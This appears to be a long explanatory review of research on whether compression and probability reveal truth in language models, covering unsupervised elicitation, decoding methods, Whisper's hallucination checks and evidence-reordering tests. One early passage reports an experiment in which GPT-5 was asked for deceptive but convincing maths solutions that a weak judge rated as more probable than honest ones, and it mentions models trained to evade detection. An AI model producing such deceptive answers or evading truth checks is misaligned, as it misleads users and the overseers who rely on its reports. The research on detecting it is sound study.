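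Qiu and colleagues also compared three kinds of model as the source of the code: base models, trained only to predict text; chat models, trained further on human preferences; and reasoning models, trained further to reason about problems with checkable answers. They had eight chatbots answer open research questions and measured how closely the coherence of each chatbot's answers followed its rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. With small models, the kind of model made little difference. As the models grew, the match improved most for base models and least for chat models, with reasoning models in between. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies that it is better to stay close to the original data, but eight chatbots are a small sample and LMArena ratings reflect what voters like as well as what is true.

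### Deceptive solutions that look more probable

One of Qiu and colleagues' experiments gives more specific support to the idea that related answers can reveal a falsehood. They gave GPT-5 difficult applied maths problems in groups of about five on closely related topics. GPT-5 tried to solve some groups honestly, while for others the researchers asked it for wrong but convincing solutions. The judge was a model with 0.6 billion weights, far too weak to follow the mathematics.

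When the judge assessed the solutions one at a time, it gave the deceptive ones a higher total probability than the honest ones. Anyone who preferred the shortest code for each solution would have chosen the deceptive solutions.

Qiu and colleagues then measured how much the solutions in a group helped the judge to predict one another:

mutual information = bits to encode the solutions separately − bits to encode them together.

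On this measure the honest solutions did better. For example, suppose five honest solutions take 2,500 bits separately and 2,300 together, while five deceptive ones take 2,400 separately and 2,250 together. The deceptive group is shorter by both counts, but the honest solutions save 200 bits by appearing together and the deceptive ones save only 150. (These figures are invented; only the direction of the difference comes from the experiment.)

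Coherence is the probability of each answer on its own plus the mutual information between the answers. In this experiment, the individual probabilities favoured deception and the mutual information favoured honesty, so the useful signal appeared only after the researchers subtracted the probabilities. The result therefore doesn't simply support choosing the most compressible set.

Their explanation is that a deceptive proof has to avoid true statements that would expose it, which can make it plausible on its own but a poor match for solutions to related problems. They also argue that making answers jointly plausible across many subjects is equivalent to being truthful, but this claim is too strong. GPT-5 had no reason to make its five false solutions follow one false theory, so the errors may have been as unrelated as the random errors in Krestnikov's study. Krestnikov's models showed little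 or no preference for the truth over a single false rule applied everywhere, and a deceiver who used such a rule could presumably make the answers predict one another very well. Qiu and colleagues also note that a model trained to evade detection might deceive differently from one asked to deceive.

### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

If ICM works because true answers predict one another, then removing mutual predictability should make it perform much worse. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including one of ICM's original developers, tested this by running several simpler methods on the same datasets.

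The simplest approach was to put a few randomly labeled examples in the prompt. Random labels can't teach a model what is true, but the examples show it what kind of task it is being given. Four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on GSM8K and about 13 on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, using one randomly labeled example came within one point of using correct labels.

Another method corrected any contradictions between the model's first guesses and trained the model on the result. On Alpaca and GSM8K, this alone almost matched training on correct labels. A third method, bootstrapping, used the model's guesses from one round as the examples for the next. On GSM8K, random labels raised accuracy only to about 61%, while correct labels raised it to 68%, and two rounds of bootstrapping closed much of that gap. Bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability indirectly, because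 the model labels each claim in light of its own earlier labels. But it doesn't calculate mutual predictability or search for the set of labels that maximizes it.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found problems with the original comparison. The prompts ended in a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number. Removing the space improved the results of the simpler methods, so the original experiments probably underestimated how well a model could do without ICM.

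On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule revealed information about the correct labels. It allowed two answers to have the same label only if they were both true or both false. One question asks for the largest European city that isn't a seat of national government, and every answer on its list had the same correct label. The rule required the model to mark all of them true or all of them false, so recognizing one obviously wrong answer could be enough to label the rest false. Some of ICM's 90.9% on this benchmark may come from that information.

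Attempts to replicate the original results failed. Using the published code and settings that Wen's team confirmed, Shrivastava and colleagues found that the accuracy of ICM's labels on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, accuracy reached about 65% and then drifted down to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar difficulties. Stopping at the peak would have given a good result, but a user without correct labels can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

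The search was also slow. For every new label, the program recalculates the probability of every old one, so the work grows with the square of the number of claims. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four large processors, while bootstrapping 1,000 examples took about 40 minutes.

With the full training sets, which are more than ten times as large, correct labels raised accuracy by about another 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, usually nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. Nobody in this work tested ICM at that size, so it may or may not do better. At the smaller size, these experiments give little evidence that finding the most mutually predictable set of answers improves much on reminding the model of the task and removing contradictions.

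### Consistent directions and conspicuous features

An earlier project had looked for truth in a model's internal activations, using consistency alone. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, took yes/no questions and gave the model each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They recorded the activations in both cases and trained a simple classifier to convert them into two probabilities: p₁, that "Yes" is true, and p₂, that "No" is true. The training used no correct answers. It minimized the average over all questions of

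(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. Giving both a probability of one half would also make that term zero, so the second term rewards confidence.

This method, contrast-consistent search, averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a classifier trained with correct answers. It also withstood misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of contrast-consistent search stayed above 82%. These results were good evidence that a model can contain a better answer than the one it gives.

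Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that consistency can't identify the truth, because every yes/no feature of a question can satisfy it perfectly. For example, a classifier could set p₁ to 1 and p₂ to 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse when the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the formula are zero. A classifier with a perfect score might therefore be tracking truth, letter counts or any other yes/no feature, depending on what stands out in the activations.

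They demonstrated this with film reviews that the model had to judge as positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the classifiers distinguished the two words perfectly. In a more realistic version, they added a random opinion of the film from an expert called Alice, and the classifiers predicted her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have the same problem, since a model's own knowledge and that of a character it is simulating can have the same formal structure.

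Wen and colleagues introduced mutual predictability partly to answer this criticism. On their three benchmarks, ICM did far better than contrast-consistent search, which scored 63% on TruthfulQA, 67% on GSM8K and 53% on Alpaca. But mutual predictability has the same weakness in principle. Suppose the labelled examples let a model recover Alice's opinion with 99% confidence and the tone of the review with 90%. The labels that follow Alice are then more compressible, because a hundred of them take about 1.4 bits, while a hundred that follow the tone of the reviews take about 15.

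In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for this weakness in newer methods. They tested bootstrapping, which had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's, along with contrast-consistent search and related classifiers, but they didn't test ICM itself. Some methods also trained on an easy task with known answers, in the hope that what the model learned would carry over to harder tasks.

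In one test the methods had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem. Adding a statement that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions, picked at random, reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually by less than 2. Of these changes, the professor's opinion misled the methods most, and human opinions would also be common in real data.

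The methods failed more seriously on political statements. Canavan and colleagues used statements labeled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about leaning, every method's answers followed leaning. When it was about accuracy, the answers still followed leaning more closely than accuracy, except those from a group of methods that combined many classifiers. A set of answers sorted by politics can be just as coherent as one sorted by truth, and for this model the political pattern appears to have been more prominent.

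The last test mixed maths solutions with political claims about how things ought to be, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. The political claims have no objectively correct answer, so a good method would be confident about the maths and undecided about the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the variation in each method's scores that came from the maths. A method equally confident about both subjects would get 50%, and an ideal one close to 100%. Every method that wasn't given correct answers for the task got below 60%, including some that were good at telling right maths from wrong. The team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that bootstrapping ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

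Combining many classifiers, or adding the easy task with known answers, sometimes helped, but no combination did well on all the tests. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could easily go unnoticed, because people would use these methods mainly where they have no correct answers to check the results against.

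## Does choosing the most probable output reduce confabulation?

A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time. Decoding is the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text, and developers can change it without retraining the model. Always choosing the most probable output would apply the preference for compression to each answer separately, because the most probable output has the shortest code.

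### How decoding works

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, but it can miss the most probable output. Suppose the first word is A with a probability of 40% or B with a probability of 60%. Only one continuation can follow A, while two equally likely ones can follow B. Greedy decoding chooses B and produces an output with a probability of 30%, although the output that starts with A has a probability of 40%.

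Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. With a beam size of 2, it would keep both A and B and find the 40% output. A larger beam usually finds more probable outputs, but only exact search is guaranteed to find the most probable one.

Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. The program raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%, and at 0.25 they become 84% and 16%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, also describes two ways to exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws from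 the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p.

### When the most probable text is empty

Every token the model adds has a probability below one, so it makes the output's code longer. Suppose a translation has 20 words and the model gives each of them 80%. Each word takes 0.32 bits and the whole translation takes 6.4, which corresponds to a probability of 1.2%. If the model gives a 2% probability to stopping before the first word, the empty translation takes only 5.6 bits. The empty translation is then more probable than the full one, even though the model would write something 98% of the time, because that 98% is divided among a huge number of possible translations. For the same reason, a stock reply such as "It depends" can have a shorter code than any careful answer.

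Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used exact search to find the most probable outputs of an English–German translation model. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable output was the empty translation. Exact search was feasible because extra words can only lower a translation's probability, so the program could abandon any partial translation already less probable than the best complete one. Beam search missed the most probable output in most cases, even with a beam size of 100, and these failures often kept the system from returning nothing. Stahlberg and Byrne traced the problem to a bias towards short translations and concluded that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors". *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, reports results in which quality peaked at a beam size of 10, beyond which the translations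 became too short.

In longer texts, searching for probable output can also lead to repetition. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model can easily predict that it will appear again. If the model gives each repeated token a probability of 99%, another 100 tokens of the phrase take about 1.4 bits, compared with 200 bits for 100 tokens of ordinary prose at 2 bits each. Ari Holtzman and colleagues reported in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) that decoding for maximum probability produced repetitive and generic text, and that beam search got stuck in a loop. Sampling from all tokens had the opposite problem, and the model made up a species of bird, the "umidauda". Holtzman's team proposed top-p sampling as a compromise. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues argued that the training objective causes repetition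 by giving too much probability to repeats and common words. Models they trained with a different objective wrote less repetitive text, even with greedy decoding or beam search.

These results are from 2019. Current chat models usually write complete answers under greedy decoding, because developers have trained them on examples of complete answers. But the old problems return when a method pushes a model far enough toward its most probable outputs. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, to make its most probable outputs even more probable. The base version began giving answers that were far too short, but the chat version did not. The researchers think chat training had taught the chat version how long an answer should be.

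### Lower temperature helps reasoning more than recall

Talwar and colleagues also measured the effect of lowering the temperature to 0.25. They used MATH500, a set of competition problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions on which guessing would score 25%:

| Model | Maths, ordinary decoding | Maths, low temperature | Science, ordinary decoding | Science, low temperature |
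|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 39.0% | 63.1% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 73.1% | 75.4% | 35.9% | 35.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, chat | 38.9% | 41.7% | 29.1% | 29.4% |

The large gain for the base model on maths probably comes from avoiding random slips. If a solution has 600 tokens and each sampled token has a 0.1% chance of ruining it, about 45% of solutions will fail. A lower temperature prevents most of these slips without giving the model any new knowledge.

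When a model recalls a fact, the answer may depend on a single name or date. If the model assigns a 40% probability to the right date and 60% to a wrong one, lowering the temperature to 0.25 reduces the chance of the right answer to 16%. If someone's birthday wasn't in the training data and the model spreads its probability over the whole year, greedy decoding will produce the same date every time, which makes the answer look more reliable but no more likely to be true. GPQA requires reasoning as well as knowledge, so the science results are only a rough measure of recall.

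*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) is the most direct test of whether probable answers are correct. It compares eight decoding methods on six benchmarks, including medical exam questions, using open models with up to about 8 billion weights. Across questions in a benchmark, answers with higher probability were usually more likely to be correct. The correlation was strongest in mathematics, weaker in medicine and general knowledge, and negative for base models on a test of following instructions.

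Decoding, however, involves choosing between answers to the same question. When Zenn and Geiping sampled 32 answers to each question, the correlation between probability and correctness was negative as often as positive and averaged about zero. Only the maths problems had a positive average. A model may give high probabilities to all its answers to an easy question and low probabilities to all its answers to a hard one. Its probabilities then help predict which questions it can answer, but not which answer to choose. The near-zero correlation also fits the earlier experiment in which deceptive solutions had a higher total probability than honest ones.

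Zenn and Geiping could almost always get more probable outputs by changing a method's settings, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No method consistently did better than sampling at a low temperature. When they took a vote among several sampled answers, counting every vote equally generally worked better than giving more weight to the more probable outputs. Among answers to a single question, probability was a better guide to correctness when most of the model's answers were correct.

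### Sharpening the probability of whole outputs

Low temperature adjusts the probabilities for one token at a time, regardless of what can follow. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) instead uses power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete output to a power, usually 4, and samples in proportion to the result.

In the example with A and B, the output that starts with A has a weight of 0.4⁴, or 0.0256. The two that start with B have weights of 0.3⁴ each, or 0.0162 together. Power sampling therefore starts with A 61% of the time. Low-temperature sampling with the same exponent instead raises the total probabilities of A and B, 0.4 and 0.6, to the fourth power, so it starts with B 84% of the time. Karan and Du argue that this difference matters for reasoning, where a first step that looks promising may lead only to improbable continuations.

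Nobody can list every possible output, so their program approximates the result, without using any correct answers. It writes 192 tokens at a time. After each block, it picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything from there, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that takes its probability into account. It does this ten times per block and generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

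| Model and task | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, maths | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, science | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% |

Low temperature alone provides 37.2 points of the largest gain, which was 51.9 points for Phi-3.5-mini on programming. The remaining gains are useful, but they don't show that the most probable output is best. A power of 4 worked better than higher values, and Karan and Du say that maximizing probability directly is not necessarily the best way to reason.

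Talwar and colleagues doubt that power sampling works for the reason its inventors give. They tested the method from *Power-SMC* (2026), which generates many candidates in parallel and periodically replaces some with copies of others. By the end, the 64 candidates had only six distinct beginnings among them. A simpler method, which kept the four most probable of 16 partial texts after every 64 tokens, solved 70.0% of the maths problems with the base Qwen model, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC.

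Talwar and colleagues also ran a comparison that comes closer to testing description length. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several complete answers and a program keeps one. They kept either the answer with the highest total log-probability, which has the shortest code, or the one with the highest average per token, which removes the penalty for length. The base Qwen model solved 62.6% of the maths problems with the shortest code, 67.2% with the best average, and 63.1% with low temperature alone. The chat version gained 0.5 points over low temperature with the shortest code and 1.6 with the best average. Phi-3.5-mini gained 2.1 points with either. On the science questions, the two rules gave almost identical results, ranging from 0.8 points below low temperature to 1.4 above it.

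Of the methods in this section, only exact search and best-of-N by total probability choose a complete output purely by its code length, and best-of-N chooses only among the candidates it has. Basic beam search also searches for the output with the shortest code but often misses it. Greedy decoding minimizes only the bits for the next token. Power sampling favours outputs with short codes but doesn't always choose the shortest, so its gains are weak evidence for preferring the most compressed output.

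Power sampling also did poorly on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested it on three base models in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). On MATH500 it beat sampling at a temperature of 0.6 by 2.4 to 3.5 points. On problems from AIME, an American competition, it had no consistent advantage over greedy decoding. With the larger of two Qwen3 models, greedy decoding solved 20.0% and 23.3% of the problems from two recent years, while power sampling solved 16.7% and 20.4%. (There are only 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points.) Power sampling also produced more answers that ended in repetition (13.1%, compared with 6.7% for ordinary sampling) and more with no final answer (22.4%, compared with 12.2%).

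The researchers then compared the smaller Qwen3 model with a version further trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This training had raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the solutions but used the trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4%. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%. When the researchers kept that opening but used the base model's own first choice at the later points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%.

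Most of the improvement therefore depended on tokens that were not the most probable under the base model. A less probable token can still begin a more probable solution, and power sampling should find such tokens, but it did not reproduce the improvement on these problems.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Whatever a model writes becomes part of the context for its next token. If a model writing a biography names the wrong university, the most probable continuation may be a professor who taught there. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied how such errors accumulate in long factual answers from open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. A program based on Claude extracted the claims and checked them against web pages.

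Larger models made fewer unsupported claims at the start of an answer, but their error rate grew faster in relative terms. On one set of questions, the smallest Qwen3 model made unsupported claims about 63% of the time at the start, and this rate rose by 14% by the end. The largest started at 11%, and its rate rose by 153%, which implies about 28% at the end. The largest model was still more accurate overall, with web evidence supporting 75% of its claims, compared with 37% for the smallest.

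Chakrabarti also examined answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and compared what followed each kind. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the next claim was unsupported 50% of the time after an unsupported claim and 29% of the time after a supported one. The effect remained in a smaller test with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. There, an unsupported claim was 1.66 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one.

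To reduce these errors, Chakrabarti ran a larger model, which the paper calls an oracle, alongside the one writing the answer. For every candidate token, the program calculates

δ = log(probability under the writing model) − log(probability under the oracle).

When the oracle strongly favours a token that the writing model underrates, the program changes the probabilities for the next few tokens. It penalizes candidates whose δ is far from the average and adjusts the rest to keep the average the same. The models' disagreement then varies less but is no smaller on average. The method does not select the writing model's most probable text, and it requires a second model with more knowledge.

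The intervention reduced the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models. For the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, the rate fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. But Chakrabarti tried several strengths and timings and reported the best combination for each model, which tends to exaggerate the effect. Four of the models were also tested on only about 20 starting texts. Chakrabarti describes the figures as an upper limit on what such a controller could do, since the program depends on the oracle. The evidence that the intervention helps is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps, because at one fixed timing, every setting that reduced the variation helped all six models.

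### Rewarding what a stronger predictor adds

Contrastive decoding also compares two predictors, but it uses the weaker one to identify what is merely easy to predict. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, the score of each token is

z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻),

where z⁺ is the stronger predictor's score for the token, z⁻ is the weaker one's, and α determines how much the difference counts. The scores are log-probabilities, up to a constant that doesn't affect the result.

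Suppose we ask whether the kakapo can fly. A weak model that knows only the general rule about birds gives "yes" a probability of 98% and "no" 2%. A stronger model has partly learned the exception and gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%. With α set to 1, contrastive decoding gives "no" about 96%. In the stronger model, the code for "no" is longer than the code for "yes", at 1.3 bits compared with 0.7. But its code for "no" is 4.3 bits shorter than the weak model's, while its code for "yes" is no shorter. Contrastive decoding therefore rewards improvement in compression over the weak model, and can reject the output with the shortest code.

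Choosing outputs by the difference between the two models' probabilities can also introduce errors. If the strong model gives a sparrow a 2% chance of being flightless and the weak model gives it 0.5%, a method that uses only the difference will choose "flightless". Contrastive methods therefore usually discard any token to which the strong model gives too low a probability. They also can't supply a fact that neither model has stored.

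One version, DoLa, contrasts the layers of a single model. It converts the output of an early layer into next-token probabilities and compares them with those from a late layer, on the theory that late layers contribute more of the facts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, trained a controller to decide at which tokens to apply the contrast, and called their method ActLCD. They tested both methods on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions, and on school maths problems:

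| Model | Truthful answers: greedy / DoLa / ActLCD | Maths: greedy / DoLa / ActLCD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 42.0% / 46.8% / 52.7% | 56.0% / 56.2% / 63.2% |
| GLM-4 | 64.3% / 59.2% / 68.9% | 60.1% / 57.0% / 64.1% |
| Mistral | 58.4% / 66.2% / 71.8% | 53.2% / 51.1% / 59.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.1% / 61.4% / 64.6% | 82.1% / 81.2% / 83.3% |

DoLa made three of the four models more truthful but reduced accuracy on maths for three of them. This may be because it helps with misconceptions, where the wrong answer is easy to predict, but interferes with routine steps in a calculation. ActLCD improved both, but its controller learned from examples labelled by people or programs, so its gains do not come from contrast alone. It also helped much less with ordinary facts, raising the share of correct facts in long answers by only 0.2 to 2.2 points for these models.

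Other results for DoLa are worse. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, found that DoLa did worse than ordinary decoding on all seven of their benchmarks when used with LLaMA3-8B. Accuracy fell from 71.6% to 70.8% on trivia questions and from 65.3% to 61.4% on a broad test of academic knowledge. Their own method partly skips some late layers, on the nearly opposite theory that errors tend to arise there. It raised accuracy by 2.0 points on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, 1.0 on trivia and 0.5 on school maths. The reported TruthfulQA score comes from the settings that did best in their TruthfulQA tests, so that gain may be somewhat exaggerated.

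## Can compression scores filter out confabulation?

Developers can score a model's outputs by compression and discard those that score badly, without changing how the model writes. They can also filter documents this way before training a model on them. Such a score would filter out false text with little computation if false text took more bits to encode than true text, but one of the most widely used filters of this kind rejects text that compresses too well.

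### Whisper's compression check

Whisper is a speech recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022. People still download its large-v3 version about 4.6 million times a month, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026). One half of Whisper analyses the audio, and the other, the decoder, writes the transcript one token at a time, as a language model does. When the audio contains only noise or silence, the decoder may write a fluent sentence that nobody said, or repeat a phrase many times.

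OpenAI described a check against such failures in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). Whisper first transcribes a 30-second window of audio at a temperature of 0. If the transcript fails either of two tests, Whisper tries again at 0.2, and so on up to 1.0. One test rejects a transcript if the average log-probability of its tokens is below −1, which means that they take more than 1.44 bits each. The other rejects it if its gzip compression ratio is above 2.4. Documentation of Whisper's transcription function by Mintlify also gives 2.4 as the default. A copy of the code on Hugging Face calculates the ratio as

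length of the text / length of the text after compression,

using zlib, which has the same compression method as gzip. The table shows how this works for a phrase that Whisper often invents:

| Transcript | Original length | Compressed length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks for watching!" once | 20 bytes | 28 bytes | 0.7 |
| Three times | 62 | 31 | 2.0 |
| Four times | 83 | 31 | 2.7 |
| Ten times | 209 | 31 | 6.7 |

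The single phrase grows when compressed because zlib adds a few bytes of its own. After the first copy, repetitions add almost nothing to the compressed size, so the ratio passes 2.4 at the fourth. An ordinary transcript in *Create transcription*, a page of OpenAI's technical documentation, has a ratio of about 1.24.

The two tests measure description length in different codes. One rejects text that takes too many bits under Whisper's own probabilities, and the other rejects text that takes too few bits under a general-purpose compressor. The second test is needed because a repetitive loop becomes very probable once it has started, so the first test may miss it.

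A high compression ratio doesn't prove that a transcript is wrong, since the formula doesn't use the audio. Someone who really says "Thanks for watching!" four times will also trigger the check. The GDELT Project quotes Whisper's creators as saying that the higher temperatures used in retries make loops less likely but also make the transcript less likely to be correct. In OpenAI's tests on seven collections of long recordings, adding the retries to beam search didn't change the average error rate, which stayed at 10.6%.

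### Most invented transcripts do not repeat

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips without speech. It wrote words for 121,378 of them, but only 9.1% of those transcripts contained a loop, so a check for repetition would have missed at least nine in ten. "Thank you" made up about a quarter of the invented transcripts, and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Zolkepli tested large-v3 on 4,421 real recordings without voices and found that it wrote words for 99.9% of them but repeated a token six or more times in a row for only 0.8%.

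Loops can be more common when a recording also contains speech. Barański and colleagues added noises to recordings of speech and detected inventions in 21.1% of the transcripts. About 80% of the transcripts with detected inventions contained loops, compared with 34% when the researchers added silence instead of noise. Both shares are probably too high, because the researchers counted only loops and phrases from a list of common inventions, so they missed any other invented sentences.

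Model size also matters. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) masked 30% of the audio in speech recordings. Loops made up 86% of the words the small version of Whisper inserted, but only 35% of those large-v3 inserted.

The most realistic test used recordings of company earnings calls with hand-checked transcripts. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) report that checkers marked 858 of 3,611 transcripts as containing invented text, while only 18 had the separate label for inventions with loops. The researchers then trained a classifier on the three scores Whisper uses (compression ratio, average log-probability and the probability of no speech). Its F1 score was 23.6%, whereas flagging every transcript would score 38% at the dataset's overall rate of invention.

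Filtering out phrases that Whisper is known to invent worked much better on recordings with added noise. Barański and colleagues removed loops and any phrase on their list of these inventions, which reduced the word error rate from 104.8% to 17.1%. (The rate can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors.) Removing the silent and noisy parts of the recordings before transcription reduced it to 8.0%, and doing both reduced it to 6.5%. Both methods use information that a compression ratio lacks, either about what Whisper tends to invent or about whether anyone is speaking.

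### Reordering the evidence

A filter could also test how a model's answer depends on the evidence. Chlon, Karim and Chlon developed such a test in *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025) for questions that come with passages, such as extracts from Wikipedia. They presented a revised version at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Their method shows a model the same passages in several orders and records the probability of a given answer each time. The truth doesn't depend on the order of the passages, so any change in the probability is a fault in the model.

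For three larger models, including Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, the reported trends imply that the average deviation grows by only 1 to 2.5 percentage points as the number of passages rises from 3 to 60. The trend reported for a small model, Qwen2-7B, implies growth of more than 100 points. A probability can't change by that much, so the figure must be on another scale or contain an error.

Averaging the probabilities over several orders shortens the code for an answer. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 90% in one order and 10% in another. Encoding the answer takes 0.15 bits in the first order and 3.32 in the second, or 1.74 on average, but it takes only 1 bit under the averaged probability of 50%. The code from the averaged probability is never longer than the mean of the separate code lengths, whether or not the answer is true. The measured saving was 0.15 bits per token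 for Qwen2-7B and 0.014 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Chlon and colleagues then calculate how much information the model would need to reach a target reliability p, such as 95%. If q is the lowest probability that the model gave the correct outcome in any order, the information needed is

p × log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, for an event with two outcomes. Raising the probability of a birthday from 1/365 to 95%, for example, takes at least 7.8 bits. The method divides the information available by the information needed. It answers if the ratio is at least 1 and otherwise abstains or looks for more evidence.

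In the paper's example, 2.89 bits are available. If q is 10%, 95% reliability requires 2.88 bits, so the ratio is just above 1 and the system answers. If q is 2%, the same reliability requires 5.08 bits, so the ratio is 0.57 and the system abstains.

Measuring the available information is the difficult part. Chlon and colleagues define this information as the average divergence between a reference that specifies the correct outcome and the model's probabilities. In their experiments the reference is the answer key, so the formula reduces to the average of −log₂ q over the different orders (with a cap), where q is now the probability the model gives the correct outcome in each order. This is the code length of the correct answer, which grows as the model becomes more wrong.

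Taken literally, the formula can therefore let bad answers through. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 10% in every order, the information available is 3.32 bits and the information needed is 2.88 bits. The ratio is 1.15, so the system answers despite the right answer's low probability.

An experiment in the paper shows the same difficulty. Chlon and colleagues gave models four passages, zero to three of which supported the right answer. Going from zero to three supporting passages raised accuracy by 45.6 percentage points and reduced hallucination by 17.6, which is good evidence that relevant passages help. The first version of the paper reported that the available information rose by 0.375 nats (0.54 bits) with each supporting passage, but the ICML version reports that it fell by the same amount. A fall makes sense if the quantity is the code length of the right answer,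 but it conflicts with a rule that treats more available information as a reason to answer.

### An audit with the answer key

Chlon and colleagues tested the complete method on 528 questions held back from a collection of 3,059. The collection combines four established benchmarks with a set of controls:

- FEVER asks whether evidence supports a claim.
- HotpotQA requires facts from several articles.
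- NQ-Open contains general questions.
- PopQA, in the selection they used, concerns obscure subjects.
- The controls have insufficient or outdated evidence.

The researchers tested Gemma-2-9B, which they had fine-tuned on the four established benchmarks, and gave it each set of passages in six orders. They fixed the threshold at 1 before the test.

The system abstained on 24.1% of the questions. Among those it answered, the reported hallucination rate was between 0.0% and 0.7%, but accuracy was only 80.5%, so about 78 of the roughly 400 answers were wrong. Chlon and colleagues scored hallucination with a separate yes/no criterion, so the low hallucination rate does not measure the chance of getting a wrong answer.

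The calculation also used the correct answers to decide when to abstain. Chlon and colleagues say that a real system would need another source for the reference, such as a database, a rules engine or a program that checks the output. If a database already contains the right answer, there is little reason to ask the model. The method seems more useful for output that a program can check, such as computer code, but the audit did not test this.

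The claims in *Predictable Compression Failures* have narrowed considerably. The first version, from September 2025, had the subtitle *Why Language Models Actually Hallucinate*, and Chlon and colleagues wrote in its abstract that their framework "turns hallucinations into predictable compression failures". The ICML version's subtitle refers instead to yes/no decisions based on supplied evidence. This version excludes questions for which no reliable check exists and describes the audit as a test of one fine-tuned model. The conference's plain-language summary adds that the goal is not to solve all hallucination in open-ended writing.

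### Probability and disagreement as warning signs

A chatbot's developers usually have neither a fixed set of passages nor an answer key. The easiest score for them to compute is the output's probability. They can then reject any answer whose code is too long, which means its probability is too low. This filter compares answers to different questions, and Zenn and Geiping's results suggest that such a score works better in that case.

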